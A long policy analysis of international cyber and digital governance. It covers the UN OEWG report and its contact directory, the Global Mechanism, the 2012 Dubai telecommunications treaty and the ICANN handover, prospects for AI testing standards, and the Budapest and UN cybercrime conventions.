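The text that the UN OEWG (2025) adopted still includes the agreed language that international law applies in cyberspace, once in the overview and again at the start of the chapter on law. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, and *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025), by the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital, overstate the damage when they describe this language as removed. The text also quotes the 2021 experts' passage on the law of war. A reference to a resolution on protecting civilians from cyber operations, which a Red Cross and Red Crescent conference had adopted in 2024, did disappear. Many governments had hoped to build on that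 resolution, but Russia denied that it rested on consensus.

### Who objected, and to what

No state blocked the report. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025), the United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs, all of which touch on gender or the UN's development agenda. Its delegate described the Sustainable Development Goals as a form of "soft global governance" that conflicts with American sovereignty. The four paragraphs impose no obligations on the United States and give nobody power to check its conduct. The United States did not raise a sovereignty objection to the paragraphs on the contact directory.

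Russia accepted the report without dissociating itself from any part of it, but then declared that an "automatic and unconditional application of international law to the digital sphere" was unacceptable. This is hard to reconcile with the report, in which states reaffirm that international law is applicable and essential. Russia presumably meant that existing law needs a treaty to adapt it, but a government accused of breaking that law could also use the statement as a defence.

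The report has one paragraph on AI. States noted that large language models had made malicious activity easier for people with few skills, and stressed the need for safe and secure AI systems and training data. China, Russia and the United States joined the consensus on this, but the chapter's only recommendation is to continue discussions. During the talks, many developing countries had asked for more attention to AI, while the United States and Israel warned against dwelling on its risks. After the adoption, Russia complained that the focus on AI and similar topics was unconstructive and increased digital inequality.

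### The contact directory

The group's most practical product is a directory of contacts. The 2015 experts had proposed a global directory of national contact points, and several regional organisations already kept their own. A text on the Cyber Policy Portal, apparently an early draft of the first OEWG's report, would have asked the Secretary-General to set up a global registry. In the adopted report, states were only to "consider nominating" a contact.

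States agreed in 2022 to create the directory. The United States and China were among those that hesitated at first, when delegations raised doubts about cost, overlap with the regional lists and sovereignty. Russia had submitted papers in favour and now describes the directory as its own initiative. Germany also made detailed proposals on behalf of a group of states from several regions, so more than one side deserves credit.

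#### What a state supplies

The rules for the directory are in an annex to a United Nations report of August 2023. A government may name a diplomatic contact, a technical contact or, where possible, both. Each can be an institution or a named official. Each entry gives the institution, a telephone number, an email address, the official's name and title, and the languages the contact works in. It contains nothing about the state's networks, past incidents or military capabilities.

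The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs keeps the directory on a protected website, and governments get access through their missions in New York. Two governments that want to talk agree on their own channel instead of using the site, so the UN does not see their messages.

Diplomats are supposed to prevent misunderstandings, and technical staff are supposed to ask for information or help. If a port's computers failed and the traffic seemed to come from servers in another country, the port's government would call or email that country's government. It would describe the incident as fully as it could, ask for more information, say how urgent the matter was, and name the agency that would handle it. The other government would answer at once if it could. Otherwise it would promise to look into the incident and perhaps estimate how long that would take. The procedures for asking and answering are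 both optional.

#### Test messages

Every six months the UN office sends each contact a "ping", a message that asks for a reply within 48 hours. If none comes, the office tries to reach that state's authorities and encourages them to update their details. The first ping went out in June 2024. According to Digital Watch, a UN official described another, in December 2024, as successful. A reply shows that somebody reads the inbox, but it doesn't show that the contact will help anyone.

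In March 2025 the UN also ran an exercise over four days in which officials practised using the directory. The Final Report calls for regular exercises of this kind.

#### The template

The UN Secretariat circulated a template for messages in spring 2025. Under the 2023 rules, a template can indicate the information a message needs, such as technical data about the incident and the nature of the request, but a state must be able to send the message even if some of it is missing. Thailand wanted to add fields for urgency and confidentiality, South Korea and Qatar wanted the template to stay flexible, and the Netherlands wanted it left out of the Final Report. The report keeps the template as a voluntary tool for further discussion.

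Delegates were reasonably cautious because a long form would be a nuisance in an emergency. But a standard form makes it easier to see what a government has left out.

#### What a contacted state must do

A contacted state does not have to do anything. It decides whether and how to respond and what information to share, subject to its own law. Telling a state that an attack is coming from its territory does not amount to accusing it of the attack. Governments may pass on what they learn to others only by mutual consent.

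The 2015 norm on answering appropriate requests for help still applies, but the directory's rules do not strengthen it. Proposals to add real-time information sharing or a way to settle disputes drew objections, and Russia, the EU and the United Kingdom were among those that opposed using the directory to pass political judgement on other states.

The directory may still be useful. A government that had no part in an attack has a strong reason to say so quickly, but it can do that only if the victim knows whom to ask. Silence is harder to interpret, because it may mean guilt, caution or an overworked office. At a 2026 meeting recorded by the United Nations, Vanuatu's delegate described the same few officials running several such channels at once, and said that confidence depends on "the certainty of what happens when one is used", which the directory does not provide.

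#### Membership and use

When the directory opened on 9 May 2024, 92 states had named contacts. By early 2025, 116 states had named nearly 300 individual contacts, and Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025) put the number of states above 120 that October. About 70 UN members had not joined. Some of them probably lack the staff, which is why the 2023 rules include an online tutorial and training for developing countries.

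There is little sign that anyone has used the directory in a real incident. The chapter on confidence-building in Dominioni and Persi Paoli's history records nominations, test messages, meetings and an exercise, but no case of one government using the directory to reach another during a real attack. Such cases may have occurred, because the exchanges are confidential and the UN does not see them. That confidentiality also prevents anyone from judging whether the directory works.

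### Reporting on oneself

Other states mostly have to rely on a government's own account to find out whether it follows the 2015 norms. UNIDIR offers governments a questionnaire, the National Survey of Implementation, in which they can record what they have done to carry out the UN's recommendations. Completing it and publishing the answers are both voluntary. The first OEWG took the same approach to sharing information in general, inviting states to do so "in their chosen format and fora, as appropriate".

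The survey can help a ministry find gaps in its own laws or make a case for foreign assistance. It is much less useful for detecting misconduct, because a government that has hidden code in a rival's power grid will not report it, and nobody is responsible for checking the answers against the evidence.

The checklist dropped from the Final Report would have been even less intrusive. It is an optional list of practical steps for carrying out each norm, which a government could use without reporting to anyone. The United Kingdom and Ireland praised it, but Russia and Iran opposed adopting it, saying that states had not discussed it fully, so there was no consensus.

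#### Why there is no peer review

ICT4Peace (2022), a Swiss-based foundation, had asked for more. It proposed that governments explain their cyber conduct to one another in a peer review, with some role for non-governmental organisations, and told the OEWG that "confidence does not breed in the dark." On the day of adoption, Portugal's delegate hoped that all states would, in the long term, report periodically on their compliance under a voluntary system.

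The UN already uses peer review. Since 2008 governments have publicly questioned each other about their human rights records, a highly domestic matter, and nearly every member has taken part. The review cannot force a government to change anything, but it lets other governments ask questions that the government under review did not choose.

Cyber conduct is a harder subject, mainly because so much of it is secret. Dominioni and Persi Paoli find that states resisted measures they considered "intrusive", including openness about cyber capabilities, mandatory templates and an attribution council suggested by Ghana. Russia and Iran also resisted tying the use of commercial spyware to the UN norms, because they feared this would make the norms look legally binding. A formal review of compliance would raise the same fear. The EU, the United States and others wanted no new confidence-building measures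 until states had carried out the eight they already had. Every government with a serious hacking force would probably have resisted a compliance review, whatever it thought of treaties.

### The Global Mechanism

The Global Mechanism replaced the OEWG in 2026. Its full title combines wording from a French proposal and a Russian one. Each year it is to meet for a week in plenary and a week in two thematic groups, one on specific security challenges and the other on building the capacity of developing countries. The groups can send draft recommendations to the plenary, which decides by consensus. A review conference every five years can change the groups.

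Organisations without formal UN consultative status can take part only if no state objects, and states need not explain their objections. The chair can then consult for up to three months, but states must agree by consensus to admit the organisation. A group of 42 states led by Chile and Canada had proposed requiring written reasons and allowing a majority vote as a last resort. China, Russia and Iran defended the right to object. Russia complained in 2025 that some non-governmental organisations and companies had used the talks to accuse states. Security companies often have the best evidence about an attack, so the right to object lets a government exclude some of the people best placed to contradict it.

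At the organisational session on 30 March 2026, delegates elected Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair. Russia objected to how her selection had been arranged beforehand, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by the Russian information-security association NAIIS, reports that at the first substantive plenary in July, Russia again pressed for binding agreements and a better directory, and proposed cyber exercises for developing countries under UN auspices. The United Nations' transcript, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, shows one delegation still suggesting the norms checklist, the directory and international law as topics for the first thematic group, a year after the Final Report had put off decisions on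 all three.

States have raised two different concerns about AI in the Mechanism. According to Digital Watch, a speaker at the March session named AI, along with ransomware and attacks on infrastructure, as a threat that calls for joint capacity-building and confidence-building. In July China submitted a position paper proposing common standards and a testing system for large models. The Mechanism's mandate covers states' use of digital technology in international security. An AI-assisted attack on a hospital fits that well, but safety testing of a company's new model is a stretch, and a state that did not want to discuss it could object that it falls outside the mandate.

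### Was consensus worth the price?

Defenders of the OEWG point first to its broad participation. The last expert groups had 25 members, whereas in the OEWG small states such as Tonga and Vanuatu spoke for themselves, and women made about half of the statements at some sessions. The Stimson Center notes that more than 35 states have now published their views on how international law applies to cyber operations, as the OEWG had encouraged them to do. A government that has put its legal position in writing will find it awkward to take the opposite one after an attack. China also stressed how rare any agreement was in 2025, and the collapse of 2017 shows that failure was a real possibility.

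Global Partners Digital argues that states committed to existing law gave up too much, too easily, that consensus had become "an end in itself", and that the weak text leaves an opening for a treaty that could undermine human rights. The cuts give this view some support, especially the loss of a use-of-force test that a wide range of countries wanted. But a treaty would need the same consensus inside the Mechanism, where its opponents can block it as easily as Russia blocked the test.

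Reaching consensus weakened oversight less than either side suggests, because there was so little oversight to give up. The proposals for an attribution council and for openness about cyber capabilities had failed to attract wide support long before the final week of negotiations. Western governments were not demanding reviewers for Russia to refuse. Focusing more on the concessions in the legal text than on the absence of reviewers makes the final bargain look more important than it was.

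The open group helps test the equality objection, because it gave every government the seat that critics of small groups had asked for. Some developing countries then used their seats to ask for more accountability. Ghana suggested the attribution council, and Cameroon wanted a working group on accountability for attacks on health infrastructure. Russia had demanded the open format but still opposed a voluntary checklist there, so its objection to being checked seems to have had little to do with how many governments took part.

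### What the three powers took on

Naming a contact and keeping the details current is the clearest duty that the OEWG persuaded states to perform. More than 120 states have accepted it, and the test messages are some evidence that they carry it out. China, Russia and the United States all agreed to the directory, and Russia has done the most to promote it. The public page gives only a general description, so outsiders cannot tell from it how reliably any of these three countries answers the tests.

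All three have made the directory ineffective for incident reporting, since none of them has to send a warning, answer one or explain its silence. The US–China channel on AI incidents could have the same gap even if its telephone line works. Russia refused to adopt the norms checklist in 2025 but agreed to more talks about it. None of the three had to accept or refuse verification, because no proposal for it came close to consensus.

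## The 2012 Dubai telecommunications treaty and control of the Internet

The UN cyber talks were about what governments do to one another's networks. Governments also argued for years over who should run the Internet, and there it was the United States and its allies that refused international oversight.

### Who runs the names and addresses

For the Internet to work, no two networks can use the same numerical addresses, and a website's name must lead to the same place from every country. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, coordinates both. It maintains the master list of top-level domains, such as .com and .ru, and allots blocks of addresses to five regional registries, which pass them on to network operators. Engineers write the Internet's technical protocols mainly in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which is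 open to anyone and whose standards are voluntary.

ICANN began work in 1998 under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which had to approve every change to the master list. In principle Washington could have removed another country's domain. Brazil, China, Iran and others objected that one government held this power, and some wanted to move it to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, where each member state has one vote. This was a fair equality objection, since the United States would hardly have let another government supervise US domains.

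### The bargain at Tunis

The UN's World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) took up the dispute in Tunis in November 2005. Its *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) calls authority over public policy on the Internet "the sovereign right of States", to be exercised by governments on an equal footing, and leaves day-to-day technical and operational matters to the organisations already handling them. One Country, the newsletter of the Bahá'í International Community, called the sentence on sovereign right an obvious compromise between governments that restrict Internet access and governments that champion free information. JURIST's *Tunis Commitment* (2005), a legal news note, concluded that the summit had in effect left ICANN in charge.

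The bargain did not specify where operation ends and policy begins. Deleting a sanctioned country's domain would take one edit to a file, but it would also be an act of foreign policy. Governments promised "enhanced cooperation" to work out their role, and two UN working groups later tried to agree on what that meant, but the second gave up in 2018. The summit also created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that, like the UN's 2026 dialogue on AI in Geneva, can discuss issues but cannot make decisions.

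### What Russia, China and others proposed in Dubai

The ITU's International Telecommunication Regulations are a binding treaty from 1988, when state monopolies ran most telephone networks and needed rules for sharing the revenue from international calls. In December 2012, delegates from 151 states met in Dubai to revise them. ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* reports 1,275 proposals.

Many of these had little to do with control of the Internet. African and Arab governments had lost income as calls moved online, and some wanted foreign content companies to pay the networks that carried their traffic. Others wanted cheaper roaming or less fraud.

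Russia went much further, backing a text with China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Algeria and Sudan that would have given member states "equal rights to manage the Internet", including the allocation of names and addresses, and a sovereign right to regulate the "national Internet segment". The treaty would then have put ICANN's work under governments and endorsed national control of networks. The text leaked during the first week, and its sponsors withdrew it within days.

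### The clauses that caused the walkout

The final treaty was much milder. Four provisions caused most of the trouble.

| Provision | What it asks | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6, security | Governments shall try to keep international networks secure and robust | A government could cite it as treaty authority for controlling its networks |
| Article 7, spam | Governments should try to prevent unsolicited bulk messages | Deciding what counts as spam means judging messages, which invites regulation of content |
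| A resolution on the Internet, attached to the treaty and not binding | Governments should have an "equal role and responsibility" in Internet governance, and should set out their positions on it at the ITU | It draws the Internet into a body where only governments vote |
| A line in the preamble on access | Member states have a right of access to international telecommunication services | Rights of this kind belong to people, and a government under sanctions could use it to demand service |

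The resolution passed late at night, after the chairman asked delegates to raise their placards so he could gauge their views. He then denied having held a vote. The following evening Iran forced a formal vote on the access line, which passed by 77 to 33. Terry Kramer, the head of the American delegation, announced soon after that the United States could not sign. eWeek's *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies* attributed the walkout to last-minute wording that extended the treaty to the Internet.

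On 14 December, 89 states signed the treaty and 55 did not (Khalil, 2012, *89 nations sign controversial UN telecom treaty*). Russia, China, Brazil, South Korea and most of Africa and the Middle East signed. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, India, Kenya and every EU member did not. Some of the 55, including India, said they needed more time, so fewer than 55 governments shared the American view.

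#### Was the refusal reasonable?

The United States' best argument was that even a mild treaty clause on the Internet, which had grown under voluntary standards and private contracts, would set a precedent by giving the ITU a role that the next conference could expand. The withdrawn Russian text showed what some members wanted that role to become. Companies, engineers and civil liberties groups, which could not vote at the conference, also opposed the drafts.

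The objections to the text itself are weaker. The treaty's first article excludes the content of telecommunications, and Hamadoun Touré, then the ITU's secretary-general, stressed that the Internet resolution was not binding. The phrase about governments' equal role came from the Tunis Agenda, which the United States had accepted seven years earlier. American officials could say, however, that the Tunis text balanced the phrase with passages on companies and engineers. The refusal to sign also did not prevent any censorship, because China and Russia were already filtering the Internet under their own laws.

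The treaty's preamble, in ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2012), fully recognises "the sovereign right of each State to regulate its telecommunications". So the treaty that the United States rejected as international control left each government free to regulate as it liked and gave the ITU no power to inspect. The Obama administration was defending private control of the Internet more than American self-government, though it was also protecting its own contract with ICANN.

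### What the treaty changed

The 2012 version began to apply provisionally to its signatories on 1 January 2015. According to an explanation published by the ITU, a state that did not join remains bound by the 1988 version, which also governs its dealings with states that did. The new clauses on security and spam therefore apply only among governments that accepted them.

Not much else changed. Soon after the conference, BusinessTech's *Global telecom treaty signed by 89 nations* (2012) predicted little effect on carriers or consumers, and later evidence mostly agrees. Three expert groups have since reviewed the regulations. ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) records two conflicting surveys. European governments asked the operators in their region and found none that used the treaty. A survey by the Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications (RCC), which groups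 Russia's telecommunications ministry with those of its neighbours, found operators that cite it in their contracts. Each survey came from a side that wanted a particular answer, but both may be right, since operators would be more likely to cite the treaty where governments had signed it.

The group could not agree on whether to suspend the discussion or call a new conference. The RCC argued that the indifference of some countries should not stop the rest from improving a treaty they use. Members also disagreed about whether a treaty was the right form of regulation, a dispute directly relevant to AI. The American and European members said that an inflexible treaty could not regulate fast-changing technology. Supporters of revision replied that governments could update the treaty regularly, as they do the Radio Regulations, the ITU's treaty on the use of radio frequencies.

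Nearly every country applies the Radio Regulations, which are as binding as the Dubai treaty and also come from the International Telecommunication Union. If two countries put different services on the same frequency near a border, neither service works properly, so each government has its own reason to follow the rules. The 55 countries that did not sign the Dubai treaty rejected it because its new clauses contained nothing they needed, not because it was a treaty between governments.

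The dispute resurfaced at the ITU's four-yearly conference in Doha in November 2026. The Internet Society, a non-profit group that supports the IETF, opposed a new Dubai-style conference in its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) because it could revive the split. African countries proposed changes to the review process. The conference ended on 27 November with 158 states signing its Final Acts. The ITU's closing announcement did not give the outcome of this dispute, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, and the agency has restricted the provisional texts to authorised users.

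### The 2016 handover

The American contract with ICANN became harder to defend in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American surveillance. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role if the Internet's users and engineers designed a suitable replacement. It said it would not accept "a government-led or an inter-governmental organization solution".

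The contract lapsed on 1 October 2016, after a federal judge rejected a request from four American states to block the handover. Since then the organisations that depend on the naming and numbering functions have overseen them. ICANN's affiliate publishes regular reports on how quickly and accurately it processes requests, and a committee made up mainly of the registries that run top-level domains compares its performance with agreed targets. ICANN's participating groups can together reject its budget or remove its board. Governments sit on an advisory committee, and the board can override the committee's consensus advice only by a large majority.

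This is real verification, and governments tolerate it because it covers so little. A registry that files a change to its own domain notices at once if the change is late or wrong, and checking that work reveals no one's secrets.

As critics point out, Washington gave up its own veto only after making sure that no rival could inherit it, and ICANN is still subject to American courts and sanctions law. But the arrangement has also protected Russia, which distrusts it. On 28 February 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains. ICANN declined two days later, saying that it had to stay neutral. If an intergovernmental body had been in charge, the request might have gone to a vote in the weeks when Russia was most isolated at the UN.

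### The twenty-year review

The UN General Assembly reviewed the Tunis outcome in December 2025 and adopted a new text by consensus. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports that the text made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, after a compromise over whether governments should have their own segment there. Digital Watch noted that the debate showed tension between state sovereignty and the multistakeholder model, in which companies, engineers and civil society help make the rules alongside governments.

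Each side then interpreted the result in its favor. The Internet Society says the review reaffirmed the multistakeholder model, while the RCC says it supports consolidating a multilateral approach among governments. As with the expert groups' paragraphs on international law and sovereignty, states agreed by leaving both readings open. Unlike those paragraphs, this text concerns a system that works whichever reading prevails. The next high-level review is due in 2035.

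### Could AI testing standards work the same way?

Technical standards are an appealing way around arguments about sovereignty because a government can adopt them under its own law without signing a treaty. A standard for testing whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen would specify the questions, the tools and coaching that testers give the model, and the score that counts as dangerous. Laboratories in Beijing and San Francisco could then compare results, which they cannot reliably do if each designs its own test. In Doha, governments made AI standards for security and interoperability a priority, and China's position paper of July 2026 had already called for global standards for testing large models.

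The analogy with the Internet fails for AI safety standards because companies have less incentive to follow them than networks have to follow Internet protocols. A network that invents its own addresses receives no traffic, so the addressing rules work without inspections. A company that skips a safety test still has a working model and may release it a month sooner. If the model later helps somebody make a weapon, most of the harm falls on others. Interoperability standards for AI, such as a common format for messages between agents, should spread much as Internet protocols did, but safety standards would need somebody to demand them.

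That demand could come from large customers, insurers or regulators. World Trade Organization rules help a little, because they require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A testing method agreed by engineers could therefore enter the law of many countries without a treaty. But trade rules allow exceptions for national security, and China and the United States would probably classify the most alarming tests as national security matters.

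#### Standards bodies are contested too

Governments have long fought over standards. In 2019 Huawei and Chinese state bodies began promoting a redesign of the Internet's basic protocol at the ITU. Western governments and the IETF opposed it, partly because they feared it would give states more control over traffic. The same year the IEEE, the engineers' association behind the Wi-Fi standards, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers because of American export controls, but lifted the ban within days. In 2018 national delegates to the International Organization for Standardization rejected two encryption methods designed by the US National Security Agency. Some suspected a hidden weakness because the agency was widely believed to have planted one in an earlier standard.

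The encryption case is the most troubling precedent for AI. A government that helps write a test also learns how to pass it, and may know what it misses. Openness offers some protection, as it did when the delegates spotted the risk in 2018. But publishing a dangerous-capability test in full would let developers train their models to pass it, and might also help attackers.

Governments also compete for seats on these bodies. In Doha, Russia failed to win a seat on the ITU's council or on its Radio Regulations Board, where its candidate got 58 votes against 111 and 70 for the winners from Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Loses UN Telecoms Agency Leadership Vote* (2026). Diplomats there described the bid as partly an attempt to gain more control over digital technology. Participation in the open bodies is also limited in practice, because following a standard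 for years takes salaries and travel that large companies can pay for and most developing countries cannot.

These disputes have delayed standards more often than blocked them, and engineers from rival countries still share the protocols their networks need. For AI, the most likely gain is a common evaluation method that no one is required to use.

### What China, Russia and the United States did

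The United States openly refused to sign the Dubai treaty and gave its reasons at the time. Its rejection of global AI governance in 2026 sounds similar, but it has much less of a working alternative to point to for AI safety than it had for the Internet in 2012.

China and Russia signed the treaty but took on almost no obligations, because its clauses on security and spam require governments only to try, set no standard of success and give nobody the job of checking. Their more ambitious proposal would have created real international authority, but mainly over a function that the United States then supervised, and it would have left governments free to act as they chose at home.

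All three agreed to the Tunis bargain but stripped its promise of enhanced cooperation of substance, and the term never acquired an agreed meaning. The only duty any of them accepted and carried out was the American handover of 2016. Washington set the terms itself, gave up a power it had never used against a rival, and left the checking to the customers.

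## Police access to data across borders

In criminal investigations, governments that insist on sovereignty have themselves asked for a binding treaty. Evidence of a crime is often stored on a computer in another country, and police may not simply collect it, because only the government there may enforce the law on its territory. The usual solution is mutual legal assistance, in which one government formally asks another to gather the evidence, but this is slow. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that the US government took about ten months on average to answer a request, and a hosting company may delete its records long before that.

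### The Budapest Convention and Article 32(b)

In November 2001 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest. Parties must outlaw hacking and computer fraud, give their police powers to secure digital evidence, and help with one another's investigations. Countries outside Europe can join by invitation. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of June 2026, including the United States, Brazil and Nigeria.

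Under Article 32(b), police in one member country may obtain data stored in another without asking the government there, if they have the "lawful and voluntary consent" of a person with legal authority to disclose it. For example, if a fraud victim in Paris opens her email account for detectives, they may copy messages stored on a server in another member country without telling that country's government. The clause does not let police hack an account or force a suspect to give up a password. According to guidance that the members adopted in 2014, a service provider is also unlikely to be able to give valid consent on its customers' behalf.

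Russia helped draft the treaty but was the only Council of Europe member that never signed it, as Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* notes. From 2004 its foreign ministry campaigned against Article 32 as a threat to national sovereignty, although G8 ministers had agreed on the provision at a 1999 meeting in Moscow.

The legal objection is that only a state can let foreign police operate on its territory, so a user's consent to share her own data is not enough. Russia also had a recent grievance from 2000, when FBI agents lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job interview, recorded their passwords and used them to copy files from computers in Russia.

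The best reply is that Article 32(b) applies only between members, so a government that ratifies has consented in advance. The clause also would not have covered the FBI's operation, because the hackers had not consented. Alexander Seger, a former executive secretary of the treaty's committee, considers the objection refuted. He argues in Just Security that Russia stayed out because it wanted control over information and had little interest in effective cooperation. The reply is legally sound, but the government on whose territory the data sits may never learn of a particular search, so it cannot tell whether foreign police kept to the rule.

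South Africa decided against ratifying the Budapest Convention, citing sovereignty, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025). *Procedure as Substance in the UN Cybercrime Convention* (Fidler, 2025) attributes the rival regional treaties that followed largely to such concerns, which arose from both how the convention was drafted and what it required.

### Russia's treaty at the UN

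In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, for a Russian resolution to draft a global treaty. The United States and the EU countries voted against it. The drafting committee first met in early 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. There the Russian delegate listed sovereignty, non-interference and human rights as the principles that should guide the text.

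Russia wanted the treaty to cover offences such as extremism and incitement to subversive activities, but it mostly failed. Countries aligned with the Budapest Convention formed a coalition that largely determined the outcome, and the committee copied most of the core provisions from that convention. Russia also backed Iran's unsuccessful attempts to vote out the human rights safeguards.

Russia did, however, get its way on the point that had kept it out of the Budapest Convention. The UN text has no counterpart to Article 32(b), so police who want data from another country almost always have to go through that country's government. The main exception, also found in the Budapest Convention, lets a country order a company that offers services there to hand over subscriber details, such as a customer's name and billing address.

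The General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime without a vote on 24 December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025.

### What the treaty requires

The final text, which has 68 articles, appears in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025).

#### Sovereignty

Article 5 requires states to respect one another's sovereign equality and domestic affairs. Under the article, the treaty does not entitle anyone to perform functions in another state's territory that local law reserves for that state's authorities. The article restricts what states may do abroad without requiring them to do anything at home. Its wording comes from the UN conventions on organised crime and corruption, to which China, Russia and the United States all belong, so the clause was easy for them to accept.

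#### The 24/7 network

Each state must name a contact who is available around the clock, with trained staff, to help with urgent investigations, whereas the UN's cyber contact directory only invites states to take part. The contact must also arrange practical help, such as technical advice or the preservation of data. The UN Secretary-General circulates the list of contacts every year, which would expose a missing one. Nobody tests whether the contacts answer, so the states that call them have to judge.

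#### Preserving and sharing evidence

The strictest duty is to preserve data. A state that receives a request must quickly secure the specified data for at least 60 days, even if the conduct under investigation is not a crime under its own law. The state does not have to hand over the data at this stage, which probably made the duty easier to accept.

Sharing the data requires a second, formal request. States must give each other "the widest measure" of help with the crimes the treaty defines and with collecting electronic evidence of any serious crime, meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. They need only "endeavour" to help with live interception. The receiving state decides what its own law allows.

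#### Refusal

A state may refuse a request for help if it "considers" that the request is likely to prejudice its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. The requested state therefore initially decides for itself whether this ground applies. But it must give reasons for any refusal, and in most cases it must first consult the requesting state about conditions that would let it help.

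The duty to give reasons can have legal consequences. In 2008 the International Court of Justice found that France had broken a similar treaty with Djibouti by not giving its reasons for refusing to share a case file, but the Court did not order France to hand over the file.

#### Review

Members of the UN Cybercrime Convention will hold a conference that must periodically review how they carry out the treaty, and each member must send it the information it requires. The conference may also set up a review mechanism, but it does not have to. Governments met in January 2026 to settle the conference's rules but could not agree on how outside groups should take part. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that the disputed proposals include restrictions on references to specific countries. Under such a rule, a rights group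 could not tell the conference which government had misused a request for data.

The lack of detail need not be permanent. The UN corruption convention was similarly vague, but six years after its adoption its members created a system in which two other states review each member's performance. China, Russia and the United States have all taken part.

States can also take a dispute to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice, but any state may opt out when it joins. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* shows that the three countries that have ratified, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, all opted out. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* argues that the clause could let other states sue Russia for sheltering hackers, and points out that Russia did not opt out of the matching clauses in the corruption and organised crime conventions,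 although China and the United States did.

### A request for server logs

Suppose Brazil and Malaysia have both ratified the treaty and have no other agreement on legal assistance. Hackers lock the records of a hospital in São Paulo, and the police trace them to a rented server in Kuala Lumpur. The server's logs would show who connected to it.

| Step | What Malaysia owes | Where it may lawfully say no |
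|---|---|---|
| 1. Brazilian police ask Malaysia's 24/7 contact to preserve the logs | Keep them for at least 60 days | (a) It considers that doing so would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. (b) Its own law would forbid the step in a similar domestic case. (c) It has substantial grounds to believe that Brazil wants to punish someone for political opinions, religion, ethnic origin or a similar reason |
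| 2. The traffic data shows that the hackers came through a provider in a third country | Quickly give Brazil enough data to identify that provider and the route | The same three grounds |
| 3. Brazil's central authority formally requests the logs | Obtain and send them as soon as possible | The same three grounds, or: (d) the request does not meet the treaty's requirements; (e) granting it would conflict with Malaysia's legal system on assistance; (f) the conduct is not a crime in Malaysia; (g) the matter is trivial; (h) Brazil can get the help under another part of the treaty; (i) data protection law forbids the transfer |
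| 4. Malaysia is investigating the same hackers | Send the logs later | It may postpone the request to protect its own case |
| 5. Malaysia is ready to send the logs | Send them | It may set conditions, and Brazil needs its consent to use the logs in a different case |

Most of these grounds would be hard to use in good faith here. Both countries must make hacking a crime, so (f) should not arise, and an attack on a hospital would be hard to call trivial. Once Brazil has sent the formal request, Malaysia must keep the logs until it decides, so it cannot let them expire by not responding. But the treaty sets no deadline for the decision.

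The request works because both governments want to catch the hackers. If the hackers worked for the government that received the request, the same officials could refuse it on national security grounds. Brazil would then have to argue with them or, if neither side had opted out, go to court.

### Who has joined, and who objects

Ninety-six countries had signed the UN Cybercrime Convention by 4 December 2026, but only three had ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications to enter into force (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). The signatories include China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Canada and two-thirds of the EU's members. India, Indonesia and Norway signed in September. The United States has not signed, and the Dutch Treaty Database did not list Japan, South Korea, Israel or Ukraine as signatories at the end of September. The treaty closes for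 signature on 31 December 2026, but countries can join after that.

Rights groups object most to the treaty's reach. Techdirt (2025), a technology blog, quotes Human Rights Watch's warning that governments will have to share evidence about any crime that carries four years in prison. In some countries, such crimes include peaceful protest, same-sex relationships and whistleblowing. Thailand, which signed the treaty, punishes insulting the king with up to fifteen years in prison.

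Supporters can reply that Sweden could refuse a Thai request for a critic's emails on several of the grounds above. The treaty also rules out any reading that permits the suppression of free expression, and Seger thinks its safeguards set a precedent for later UN treaties on crime. But refusal is optional, and Cambodia, which also signed and has its own law against insulting its king, might agree to such a request. Agreeing would arguably break the treaty, but only member states can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, and neither Thailand nor Cambodia would have a reason to.

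The US Chamber of Commerce called the treaty "fundamentally flawed", according to the think tank CEPA. Companies also complain about secrecy. Nick Ashton-Hart, who led an industry delegation to the talks, told Lawfare's podcast that the treaty was "really a secret data access system". A state can ask for its request to stay confidential and for the user not to be told. Police often need that secrecy, though, because a suspect who learns of a request may destroy evidence, and the Budapest Convention allows it too.

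Fidler thinks both sides have missed the main change, that the treaty amounts to a global agreement on legal assistance for all kinds of crime. Members of the Budapest Convention often still need a separate agreement with the United States, whose companies hold much of the world's digital evidence, and the United States has negotiated few such agreements. The treaty therefore appeals to developing countries, but it would be much less useful to them if the United States stayed out. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy attributes American hesitation partly to doubts that countries such as Russia would adopt real safeguards, and partly to an old fear that UN treaties infringe on American sovereignty.

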